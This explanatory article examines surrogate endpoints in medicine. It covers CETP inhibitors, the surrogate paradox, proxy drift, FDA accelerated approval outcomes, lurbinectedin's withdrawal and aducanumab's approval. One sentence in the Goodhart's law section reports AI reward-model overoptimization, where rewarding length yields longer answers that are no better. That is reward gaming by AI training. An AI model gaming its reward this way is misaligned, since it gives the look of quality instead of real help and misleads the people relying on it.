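Researchers still disagree about how much of this came from side effects. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It did the same in animals that lack CETP, so these effects cannot come from blocking that protein. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, therefore treat the harm as specific to torcetrapib. But blood pressure alone doesn't account for the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose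 pressure rose less, and the excess deaths included some from infection and cancer.

*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review of the HDL theory, objects that side effects would have had to be enormous to both cause the observed harm and cancel the benefit expected from so much extra HDL. Its arithmetic is crude, since it treats the 25 percent rise in cardiovascular events as a rise in deaths. But the dalcetrapib trial supports its conclusion, because that drug barely affected blood pressure and still did not help.

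Torcetrapib probably failed both because raising HDL did little good and because the drug was toxic. The results for anacetrapib, a later drug in the same class without the toxicity, fit this explanation. In a trial with 30,449 patients, anacetrapib doubled HDL but cut the rate of major coronary events only from 11.8 to 10.8 percent, about what its effect on LDL would predict. Nurmohamed and colleagues, some of whom work for a company developing another such drug, use this result to argue that drugs in the class should aim to lower LDL. Armitage and colleagues see the same pattern in the genetic data but judge the benefit too small for routine use.

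Early studies of torcetrapib had already shown the rise in blood pressure. Among the blood proteins that changed within three months of treatment, Brody and colleagues also found several that genetic evidence links to higher blood pressure. Measuring many markers may therefore catch some side effects early, although these researchers already knew which harms to look for.

### The surrogate paradox

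Suppose that 20 percent of patients with some disease die within five years. A new drug improves a marker, and this improvement really does save lives, enough to cut mortality by 4 percentage points. The drug also damages the heart, which adds 5 points:

$$20 - 4 + 5 = 21$$

Mortality rises from 20 to 21 percent, so the drug causes one extra death for every hundred patients who take it. Yet the marker improves in the trial, and among the patients on the drug, those with better markers still live longer. If both effects grow in proportion to the dose, doubling the dose improves the marker further and raises mortality to 22 percent. The harm is also hard to detect directly, because a trial would need about 51,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 21 percent mortality from 20 percent.

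Something similar happened with early cholesterol treatments. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials in which diets, hormones and older drugs lowered cholesterol by 10 percent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, as intended, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths were 1 percent higher.

A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the marker and a better marker improves the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They showed that it can occur even with markers that meet several formal definitions of a surrogate, and they proposed stricter definitions that exclude it. VanderWeele (2013) showed that a positive association between marker and outcome does not guarantee that a drug moves both in the same direction (surveyed in *A Distributionally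 Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, 2026).

VanderWeele traced the paradox to three possible sources. The first is a harmful effect that bypasses the marker, as in the example. The second is confounding, where something else, such as a less aggressive tumour, produces both the good marker and the good outcome. The third is that the drug may improve the marker in patients whose health doesn't depend on it and worsen it in patients whose health does. A drug could, for example, raise a marker by 10 points in 90 patients of the first kind and lower it by 10 points in 10 of the second. The average would rise by 8 points, but the only patients whose health changed would get worse, even if the drug had no side effects.

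Statisticians have also found conditions that rule the paradox out. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) credits Wang and Taylor (2002) with three that are sufficient together, though not necessary. As before, $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the marker and $T$ the outcome, with higher values better for both. Let $m_1(s)$ be the average outcome of treated patients whose marker equals $s$, and $m_0(s)$ the same for untreated patients. In their usual form, the conditions are:

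- Among treated patients, a better marker never goes with a worse average outcome: $m_1(s)$ does not fall as $s$ rises.
- At every marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: $m_1(s) \geq m_0(s)$.
- Treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upwards: $P(S > s \mid Z=1) \geq P(S > s \mid Z=0)$ for every $s$.

The proof takes one line:

$$E[T \mid Z=1] = E[m_1(S) \mid Z=1] \geq E[m_1(S) \mid Z=0] \geq E[m_0(S) \mid Z=0] = E[T \mid Z=0]$$

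The first inequality holds because treated patients have better markers and $m_1$ never falls. The second holds because treatment does no harm at a given marker value. The drug in the invented example breaks that no-harm condition because it damages the heart whatever the marker value. A trial that measures only the marker can test how treatment shifts the marker, but checking the other two conditions requires data on outcomes.

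### Proxy drift

A company that relies on a marker in a new trial has to assume that the link between marker and outcome found in earlier trials still holds. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers two studies, one that measured both the marker and the outcome and a second that measured only the marker. The problem is to judge whether the treatment in the second study could be doing harm. Earlier methods for estimating that risk depend on strong assumptions, such as straight-line relationships and normally distributed data.

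Proxy drift occurs when a measure's link to what it stands for weakens as treatments, populations or incentives change. A new class of drug often causes it. Cholesterol was a poor guide to total mortality in the 50 older trials. It was then a good guide for simvastatin, which lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent in a large Scandinavian trial, but a poor one again for torcetrapib.

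A marker that predicts patient outcomes for one class of drugs can still predict them for a new class. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which trials had shown to prevent strokes and heart attacks. They doubted it for calcium channel blockers, a newer and much more expensive class that doctors were prescribing widely without such trials. One observational study had linked these drugs to more heart attacks. Blood pressure has nevertheless remained a validated surrogate.

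Later treatments can separate a marker from the outcome even when the drug under test stays the same. Take a cancer drug that delays progression from six months to nine. How much this changes survival depends on what happens to patients afterwards, as these invented figures show:

| After progression | Survival on old drug (months) | Survival on new drug (months) | Gain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
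| Patients live 6 more months | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Better later treatments let them live 30 more months | 36 | 39 | 3 |
| The same, and patients on the old drug switch to the new one and gain 3 months from it | 39 | 39 | 0 |

When patients die soon after progression, as most did in the ovarian cancer trials described earlier, the three months gained from the new drug extend survival by a quarter. When later treatments are better, the same three months extend it by only 8 percent, which a trial can easily miss because survival after progression varies so much between patients. If control patients switch to the new drug after progression, the difference vanishes even though the drug works. So when a trial finds no difference in survival, the drug may be useless, its toxicity may cancel its benefit, or the control group may have got the benefit later, and progression data alone cannot show which.

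Drift matters for computer-generated markers too. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models trained on untreated patients to predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers could score treated patients before and after treatment and treat the change in score as the drug's effect. This works only if treatment leaves the relationship between the recording and the disease unchanged, which nobody can verify without outcomes from treated patients. The paper proposes collecting a small number of real outcomes and using them to correct the predictions.

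### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this, all of which have counterparts in medicine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a marker is imperfectly correlated with benefit. A drug's marker result is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its real benefit and $\xi$ is everything else that affects the marker, including luck. A company that picks the drug with the highest $M$ tends to pick one with a high $\xi$. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a drug that scores 20 points above average has an expected benefit only 10 points above average. Choosing on the marker still helps in this case, but less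 than it appears to. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result can be much worse when extreme values are more common in $\xi$ than in $G$. Among the very highest scorers, a better score can then go with a smaller benefit.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure outside the range in which it correlated with the outcome they care about. Fluoride is a plausible case. Denser bones are ordinarily stronger, but fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent and produced bone of a different quality.

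In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. Dalcetrapib and HDL fit this closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

CAST is harder to classify as a case of Goodhart's law. The law concerns what happens when people select or optimise on a measure, and a toxic drug would be toxic even if nobody had measured anything. But selecting drugs on the marker alone lets toxic ones through, because the marker doesn't reflect the harm.

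None of these failures requires dishonesty. The cardiologists who prescribed flecainide believed it would save their patients, and their marker readings were accurate. Adversarial Goodhart, by contrast, involves people trying to game the chosen proxy, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes. Even this does not require false data, since a company can follow the rules and still choose the endpoint on which its drug is likely to look best.

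## What accelerated approval requires and how often benefit is confirmed

Accelerated approval is provisional because a marker can mislead in many ways. The FDA converts it to regular approval if the confirmatory trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

For cancer drugs, the FDA has converted about four accelerated approvals to regular approval for every one it has withdrawn. That ratio overstates how often the drugs have been shown to help patients, because the agency often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Researchers who looked for longer survival or better quality of life found such a benefit in fewer than half of cases.

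### From a marker to a verdict

An accelerated approval covers one use of a drug, called an indication, such as treating small cell lung cancer that has grown despite chemotherapy. A drug can have several indications and lose one without losing the rest, so most studies count indications instead of drugs.

Accelerated approval starts with a trial in which the drug improves a marker. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of these trials have few patients and no control group. FDA officials then judge whether the effect on the marker is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. They have no numerical threshold for this judgment, such as a minimum trial-level association.

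If regulators approve the drug, they agree with the company on follow-up trials and deadlines. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 requirements for follow-up trials, covering 140 indications approved between 2012 and mid-2021. The median time allowed was 3.5 years.

When the results arrive, the FDA decides whether they verify the benefit. If the trial fails, the company may give up the indication voluntarily, or the FDA may either start proceedings to remove it or leave the drug on sale and ask for another trial. The FDA calls approvals that remain in place after a failed trial "dangling". Successful drugs can also wait a long time for regular approval. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 71 US cancer approvals that rested on trials without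 a control group and later became regular. Conversion took between 166 days and 17.6 years.

### What the 2022 law changed

For thirty years the FDA had little power to make a company start its confirmatory trial promptly. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a law firm's summary, some trials had no final protocol or no patients more than a year after approval. Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which made four main changes:

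- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards.
- The FDA may set conditions for the trial, including enrolment targets, the protocol and a target completion date.
- Companies must report on their progress every six months.
- The FDA may withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial with "due diligence", which now includes meeting those conditions, and the procedure for withdrawal is clearer.

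FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) describes these powers as new regulatory "teeth". The FDA can choose whether to use the most important one. By statute, it "may require, as appropriate," that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, as quoted on the page for its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *FDA to require confirmatory trials be underway prior to accelerated approval* (2025) reports that the FDA wrote in the draft that it "generally" intends to require this.

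A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date and the company has made enough progress to make that date credible, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Confirmatory Trials for Accelerated Approvals*. Officials will look at how fast patients are enrolling and how many hospitals have opened the trial, but the FDA has not said what proportion of patients must have joined by the approval date. It expects companies to propose their own benchmarks before they apply. Fierce Pharma's *FDA looks to clarify confirmatory trial mandate for accelerated approvals* adds that for some rare diseases, longer follow-up of an earlier trial may be enough. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that under a companion draft from December 2024, the FDA would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

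Starting the confirmatory trial early matters because recruitment gets harder once the drug is on sale. Patients who can get it from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a survey of the programme, cites a finding that companies that waited until after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start the trial.

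Cancer regulators had begun to insist on earlier confirmatory trials before the guidance existed. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would not grant an accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a drug that looked safe and effective. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in which the share of cancer approvals with a confirmatory trial already running rose from 63 percent in 1992–2013 to 85 percent in 2014–2024. Over the same periods, the median time to conversion fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal from 9.5 to 3.2 years. These medians probably overstate the improvement because they exclude approvals that are still undecided. The recent period has more of those, so its slowest cases are missing.

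It is too early to say how much the law has achieved. The guidance on trials under way was still a non-binding draft in August 2026. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* provides early data from January 2024. Of 52 accelerated approvals for drugs that the FDA had designated as breakthroughs, seven had follow-up studies that had not started, a median of 13 months after approval.

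### How late the trials run

Of the 177 trials that Deshmukh and colleagues examined, 100 had finished or were due by September 2021, and 54 of those were late. Delays were much more common outside cancer, where 15 of 16 trials were late, compared with 39 of 84 in cancer. Half of the 54 late trials eventually met the requirement, a median of one year after the deadline. Three ended in withdrawal, and the other 24 were still unfinished, typically almost two years overdue.

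*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, which IntuitionLabs attributes to the drug company Amgen, gives a more favourable picture. It counts 107 approvals that were still open at the end of 2021. In 77 of them, the drug had been on sale for less than 3.2 years, the usual time to conversion, so the lack of a result did not suggest a problem. Of the other 30, 22 were on schedule, but 12 of those were on schedule only because the FDA had agreed to revised dates. In those 12 cases, the companies had kept to their agreements, but patients still had to wait longer than planned to learn whether the drugs worked.

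According to IntuitionLabs, a government inspector general found in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 were past their original planned completion dates, including four that were between five and nearly twelve years late.

Delays also affect studies that the FDA orders for other reasons. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, analysed the agency's data and found hundreds of studies behind schedule. The total includes medical devices and safety studies, so it doesn't measure accelerated approval specifically, but the weakness is similar. The leading example is Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 against the advice of some of its own experts and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Liver damage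 was one of the risks the study was supposed to assess, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

### What the confirmatory trials found

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. The researchers used FDA records, trial registries, journal articles and company press releases to find out what happened after approval. For the 46 indications approved by the end of 2017, more than five years had passed, which should have been long enough to establish whether the drugs had a clinical benefit.

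The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 indications (63 percent) to regular approval. Another 10 (22 percent) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15 percent) were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 indications (43 percent) and neither for 19 (41 percent), so about half of the 39 with results showed a benefit. The other 7 (15 percent) had no results yet. Even if the trials for all 7 succeed, the share of the 46 with a demonstrated benefit will reach only 59 percent.

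Since the FDA converted 29 indications and only 20 showed either benefit, it must have converted at least nine without evidence of longer survival or better quality of life. Liu and colleagues examined the reasons for conversion in a second analysis, which covered all 48 conversions among the 129 approvals:

| Basis for conversion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 | 40% |
| Progression-free survival | 21 | 44% |
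| Response rate and how long responses lasted | 5 | 10% |
| Response rate alone | 2 | 4% |
| Converted despite a negative trial | 1 | 2% |

They report that 29 of the 48 conversions relied on surrogates, evidently counting the one that followed a negative trial. Some of these conversions may be sound, since progression-free survival is a good surrogate in some cancers. Response rate is harder to defend as confirmation, because it is usually the marker that left the drug's benefit in doubt.

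In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval was for a different indication from the original one. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) explains that the new indication was usually broader and often involved patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A drug that helps those patients may well help sicker ones too, but the trial supporting regular approval has not shown that it does.

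Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts a drug to regular approval, since it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to remove the drug. Larger or longer trials might still find benefits that the confirmatory trials missed, and some of the benefits the study counted may be too small for patients to notice.

An earlier study from the same Harvard research group found fewer survival gains. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway*, reports that Bishal Gyawali and colleagues looked at 93 cancer indications approved from 1992 to May 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them, or 20 percent. For another 20 percent, the drug improved the same surrogate used for approval, and for 21 percent it improved a different one. Gyawali asked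 "why mandate confirmatory trials at all?" if the same surrogate is good enough for confirmation.

FDA officials had reviewed 93 cancer indications from the same period and called the programme a success because only 5 percent of the confirmatory trials had failed. But 40 percent of the approvals still awaited confirmation, and the agency had decided which endpoints counted as confirmation. In a commentary published with Gyawali's study, professors at the University of Pennsylvania wrote that the FDA was using its own surrogate endpoints to congratulate itself.

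Unlike Gyawali's study, Liu's also counted gains in quality of life and left out drugs with less than five years of follow-up, so the rise from 20 percent in Gyawali's study to 43 percent in Liu's doesn't show that newer drugs are twice as good. Similar differences in method affect conversion and withdrawal rates. In the table below, the row for 46 indications comes from Liu and colleagues, and the row for 166 comes from *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The other two rows come from IntuitionLabs' survey.

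| Accelerated approvals counted | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1992 to May 2017 | 93 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Cancer, 2013 to 2017, after more than five years | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Cancer, 1992 to 2022, status in August 2024 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| All diseases, 1992 to 2021 | 278 | 50% | 12% | 38% |

By May 2026, 124 accelerated approvals for cancer had been converted to full approval and 31 had been withdrawn, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026).

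Outside cancer, the FDA has been slow to act when required trials fail to confirm a drug's benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 86 required trials for drugs approved from 1992 to 2018. Companies fulfilled 80 percent of the requirements. Nine trials, involving eight indications, failed to verify that the drug worked. Three of those indications later received regular approval because other trials succeeded. Only one, for the antibiotic combination dalfopristin/quinupristin, lost its approval because of the failed trial, more than eleven years after the approval was granted.

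All these figures leave out drugs that win regular approval on a surrogate endpoint, whose makers don't have to confirm the benefit. In cancer this is now the larger group. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a recent JAMA study of adult cancer approvals over two decades. Most were regular approvals that expanded a drug's uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. The researchers complained that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little. Despite its delays, accelerated approval does require drugmakers to find out whether patients benefit.

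### Lurbinectedin

Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) shows how long the process can take even when every trial is completed. In June 2020 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for metastatic small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The evidence was a trial with no control group that measured how often tumours shrank and how long the responses lasted. It could show that the drug was active against the cancer, but not that patients would do better on it than on chemotherapy already available to them.

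About six months later, a randomised trial called ATLANTIS failed, as Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer* recounts. The FDA refused a petition to withdraw the approval. Pink Sheet's *Failed Confirmatory Trial Won't Force Withdrawal Of Zepzelca's Accelerated Approval* reports that the agency left the drug on sale while two more trials with different designs went ahead. The FDA could reasonably argue that ATLANTIS hadn't tested the approved treatment, lurbinectedin alone, because the trial had combined it with doxorubicin.

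The next trial, LAGOON, did test it. Investigators randomly assigned 724 patients at more than 200 sites to one of three groups, with overall survival as the main endpoint. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, gives the results:

| Treatment | Patients | Median survival | Serious side effects from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurbinectedin alone, at the approved dose | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
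| Lurbinectedin at a lower dose, with irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
| Topotecan or irinotecan, chosen by the doctor | 242 | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

Patients on lurbinectedin alone had a median survival two months shorter than patients on ordinary chemotherapy. Among those whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord, the gap was about three months, though that comparison included only 114 people. These medians don't show that the drug extends survival, though they don't prove that it shortens it either. Lurbinectedin was much easier to tolerate than chemotherapy, which some patients might reasonably value.

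The manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), announced the result on 12 June 2026 and said in August that it would ask the FDA to remove the indication. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, more than six years after granting it and almost six years after the first failed trial.

Lurbinectedin remains on sale for another use. In October 2025 the FDA approved it together with atezolizumab, an immunotherapy, as maintenance treatment for extensive-stage small cell lung cancer. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that in the trial behind that approval, median survival was 13.2 months with both drugs and 10.6 months with atezolizumab alone. The death rate with both drugs was 0.73 times the rate with atezolizumab alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.95). Many conversions rest on this kind of success at an earlier stage of treatment, but for lurbinectedin it would have been a poor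 guide to the drug's benefit in its original use.

In the same week as the withdrawal, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for accelerated approval of ifinatamab deruxtecan, another drug for small cell lung cancer. The application was based on response rates in a mid-stage trial. Fidler (2026) reports in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* that the FDA had indicated the data were not sufficient, and that the companies withdrew before the decision due by 10 October. The FDA did not formally reject the application, and one case doesn't establish a stricter policy. Earlier that month, the FDA (2026) had granted accelerated approval to a new breast cancer treatment.

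### The case for the pathway

A drug without a proven benefit may still work. The seven indications without results in Liu's study may yet show a benefit, and some of the 19 that showed no gain may have failed for reasons unrelated to the drug. A trial can miss a real survival benefit if control patients switch to the new drug, as in the invented example of delayed progression. Cliff told reporters that "plenty of these drugs end up being good drugs," and he wanted to know sooner which ones (Advisory Board, 2024).

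When a drug is very effective, some patients would die while regulators waited for survival data. The usual example is imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia that reached patients through accelerated approval. Its benefits turned out to be so large that Gyawali and colleagues call it lifesaving rather than life-prolonging, but they also call it atypical. Most cancer drugs have much smaller effects, and for these even an impressive result on a surrogate marker may not mean longer survival.

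Naci and colleagues estimated the overall benefit of early access to cancer drugs. They calculated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, received drugs for 90 cancer indications that had accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, before those indications were converted to regular approval or withdrawn, or the period ended. About 45 percent of these patients got a drug that extends survival, while 17 percent got one for a use that later lost its approval. In their model, early access added about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or roughly eleven months for each patient whose drug extends survival.

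Three approvals produced 68 percent of that gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for non-small cell lung cancer. Counting successes and failures therefore undervalues the pathway, because a few large successes can outweigh many failures. But the total also doesn't show that most patients received a drug with no demonstrated survival benefit. The estimate is somewhat generous because, when a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assumed it was for the one that extends survival.

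Supporters also point to results from ordinary medical practice. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs for solid tumours during their accelerated approval period with existing treatments, and found that most of the new drugs had better outcomes. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. A bigger problem is that the study did not assign patients to treatments at random, so those who got the new drugs may have been healthier to begin with.

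Withdrawals count against particular drugs, but they also show that the pathway can remove drugs whose benefit isn't confirmed. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, although the time to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. IntuitionLabs' survey includes both a slow withdrawal and a fast one. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, kept its approval for twelve years before the FDA withdrew it for lack of benefit. Pepaxto, for multiple myeloma, was approved in February 2021. In its confirmatory trial, more patients died on it than on the comparison drug, and the FDA issued its final withdrawal decision three years after the approval.

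## Aducanumab and the approval based on amyloid removal

One of the most disputed accelerated approvals went to aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm), a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Of the drug's two large trials, one had found slower decline and the other had found no benefit. The manufacturer, Biogen, later discontinued the drug and stopped the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug slows decline.

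Two newer drugs that remove amyloid modestly slow decline, so amyloid looks like a better surrogate now than it did in 2021. Researchers still disagree about how well amyloid predicts benefit and whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

### Amyloid and the scan that measures it

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that clumps into plaques in the brain, sometimes decades before any symptoms. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up sets off Alzheimer's disease by damaging nerve cells directly and causing another protein, tau, to form tangles inside them, until the cells die. If that is right, removing amyloid should slow the decline. But amyloid might start the disease and matter much less once memory has begun to fail, in which case removing it then would be too late.

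A PET (positron emission tomography) scan can show amyloid plaque in a living patient. A technician injects a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to plaque, and the scanner records where the tracer collects. Analysts divide the signal from the affected parts of the brain by the signal from a reference region, which was the cerebellum in the aducanumab trials. A ratio of about 1.10 is one proposed boundary between a normal scan and one that shows amyloid.

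The trials' clinical endpoint was the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas such as memory, judgment and personal care. Each rating is 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 18, and a higher total is worse.

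### Two identical trials with different results

Biogen started the trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, a month apart in 2015. They shared a design, which Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues describe in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2022). The patients had amyloid on a scan and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. They were randomly assigned to infusions of placebo, low-dose aducanumab or high-dose aducanumab every four weeks for 76 weeks.

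Both trials included a futility analysis, a check partway through so that patients would not keep taking a drug that was very unlikely to work. An outside firm used data from roughly the first half of the patients to calculate each trial's chance of ending in a significant result. The trials would be considered futile if that chance was below 20 percent for both doses in both trials. It was, and Biogen stopped the trials on 21 March 2019.

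The futility analysis assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both trials, so it used their combined results to predict the missing data. But decline on the high dose was 18 percent less than on placebo in EMERGE and 15 percent more in ENGAGE. When researchers redid the calculation for each trial separately, the high dose had a 59 percent chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE, and the stopping rule would not have stopped the trials. The analysis had also left out visits between its cutoff and the halt. Including them added 65 percent more observations, and in October 2019 Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

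| High dose compared with placebo at 78 weeks | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial, all groups | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| Worsening on placebo (CDR-SB points) | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Drug's effect on CDR-SB (95% confidence interval) | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | +0.03 (−0.26 to +0.33) |
| Drug's effect on the amyloid ratio | −0.278 | −0.232 |
| High-dose patients whose ratio ended at 1.10 or below | 48% | 31% |

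In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, and they also did better on three other scales of thinking and daily function. In ENGAGE, the high dose had no significant effect on any of the four scales, and the low dose had none in either trial.

Amyloid fell about five-sixths as much in ENGAGE as in EMERGE. If benefit were proportional to amyloid removal, the EMERGE result would imply a benefit of about 0.33 points in ENGAGE, which is outside ENGAGE's confidence interval. But the EMERGE result is uncertain too. By a rough calculation, if the drug worked equally well in both trials, chance would produce a gap this large between their results about one time in twenty. Averaging the trials, weighted by their precision, gives a benefit of 0.18 points, with an interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03, so together they are compatible with a small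 benefit or none.

Biogen attributed the different results in ENGAGE and EMERGE to dosing. In the high-dose group, patients with a gene variant called APOE ε4, which makes brain swelling on the drug more likely, at first had a lower target dose. Biogen raised that target in March 2017, and more EMERGE patients received the full dose because that trial enrolled later. ENGAGE patients who had the chance to receive a full course did about as well as comparable patients in EMERGE.

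This is plausible, but Biogen identified the subgroup after seeing the results. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, pointed out that the low dose did better than the high dose in ENGAGE. Patients without the variant, whose target was the full dose from the start, also benefited less than those with it. Another explanation is that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include nine patients who declined very fast, compared with four or five in each of the other groups. Excluding all such patients changes the ENGAGE result from 2 percent worse than placebo to 6 percent better, still far from EMERGE's 22 percent.

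### The switch to accelerated approval

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the trial findings at a conference in Philadelphia with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. According to *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022), a congressional staff report, the FDA and Biogen agreed in June 2019 to analyse the data together, and Biogen completed its application in July 2020. For the next nine months the FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence of clinical benefit.

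On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisory committee whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab works. Ten of the 11 members voted no and one was uncertain. In another item in its *Draft Questions* (2020), the FDA asked whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease. That is separate from whether such an effect predicts a benefit, and Dunn told the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The members mostly accepted that the drug removed plaque but doubted that this was related to how patients fared.

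The FDA's staff were divided. The clinical reviewer found EMERGE exceptionally persuasive, and he and the clinical pharmacology team recommended ordinary approval. Massie recommended against approval. An internal council of experts discussed the application on 31 March and 7 April 2021 and gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval.

Officials did not seriously consider accelerated approval until then. They put it to the agency's senior drug officials on 26 April. Most of those who took a position supported it, but the head of biostatistics thought the evidence too weak for any kind of approval. The FDA told Biogen of the new route two days later and approved the drug on 7 June.

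The same day, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. He acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval, because the meeting had focused on evidence of clinical benefit. The internal council had not considered it either.

The decision also contradicted the FDA's 2018 guidance, in which the agency wrote that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on markers such as amyloid was reasonably likely to predict benefit. Officials later told the House committees that they had relied on data from three drugs, aducanumab and the newer lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of these data had not been available in November. The FDA could have reconvened its advisory committee to examine this new evidence for amyloid as a surrogate, but chose not to.

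Three members of the committee resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote two of the accelerated approval studies described earlier, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

### The dispute over the link between amyloid and decline

Massie found no compelling correlation between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient's CDR-SB score changed. The scans also suggested that the drug removed more plaque in patients without the APOE ε4 variant, although carriers seemed to benefit more. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reports that seven committee members cited Massie's review when they argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that amyloid was not an adequate surrogate.

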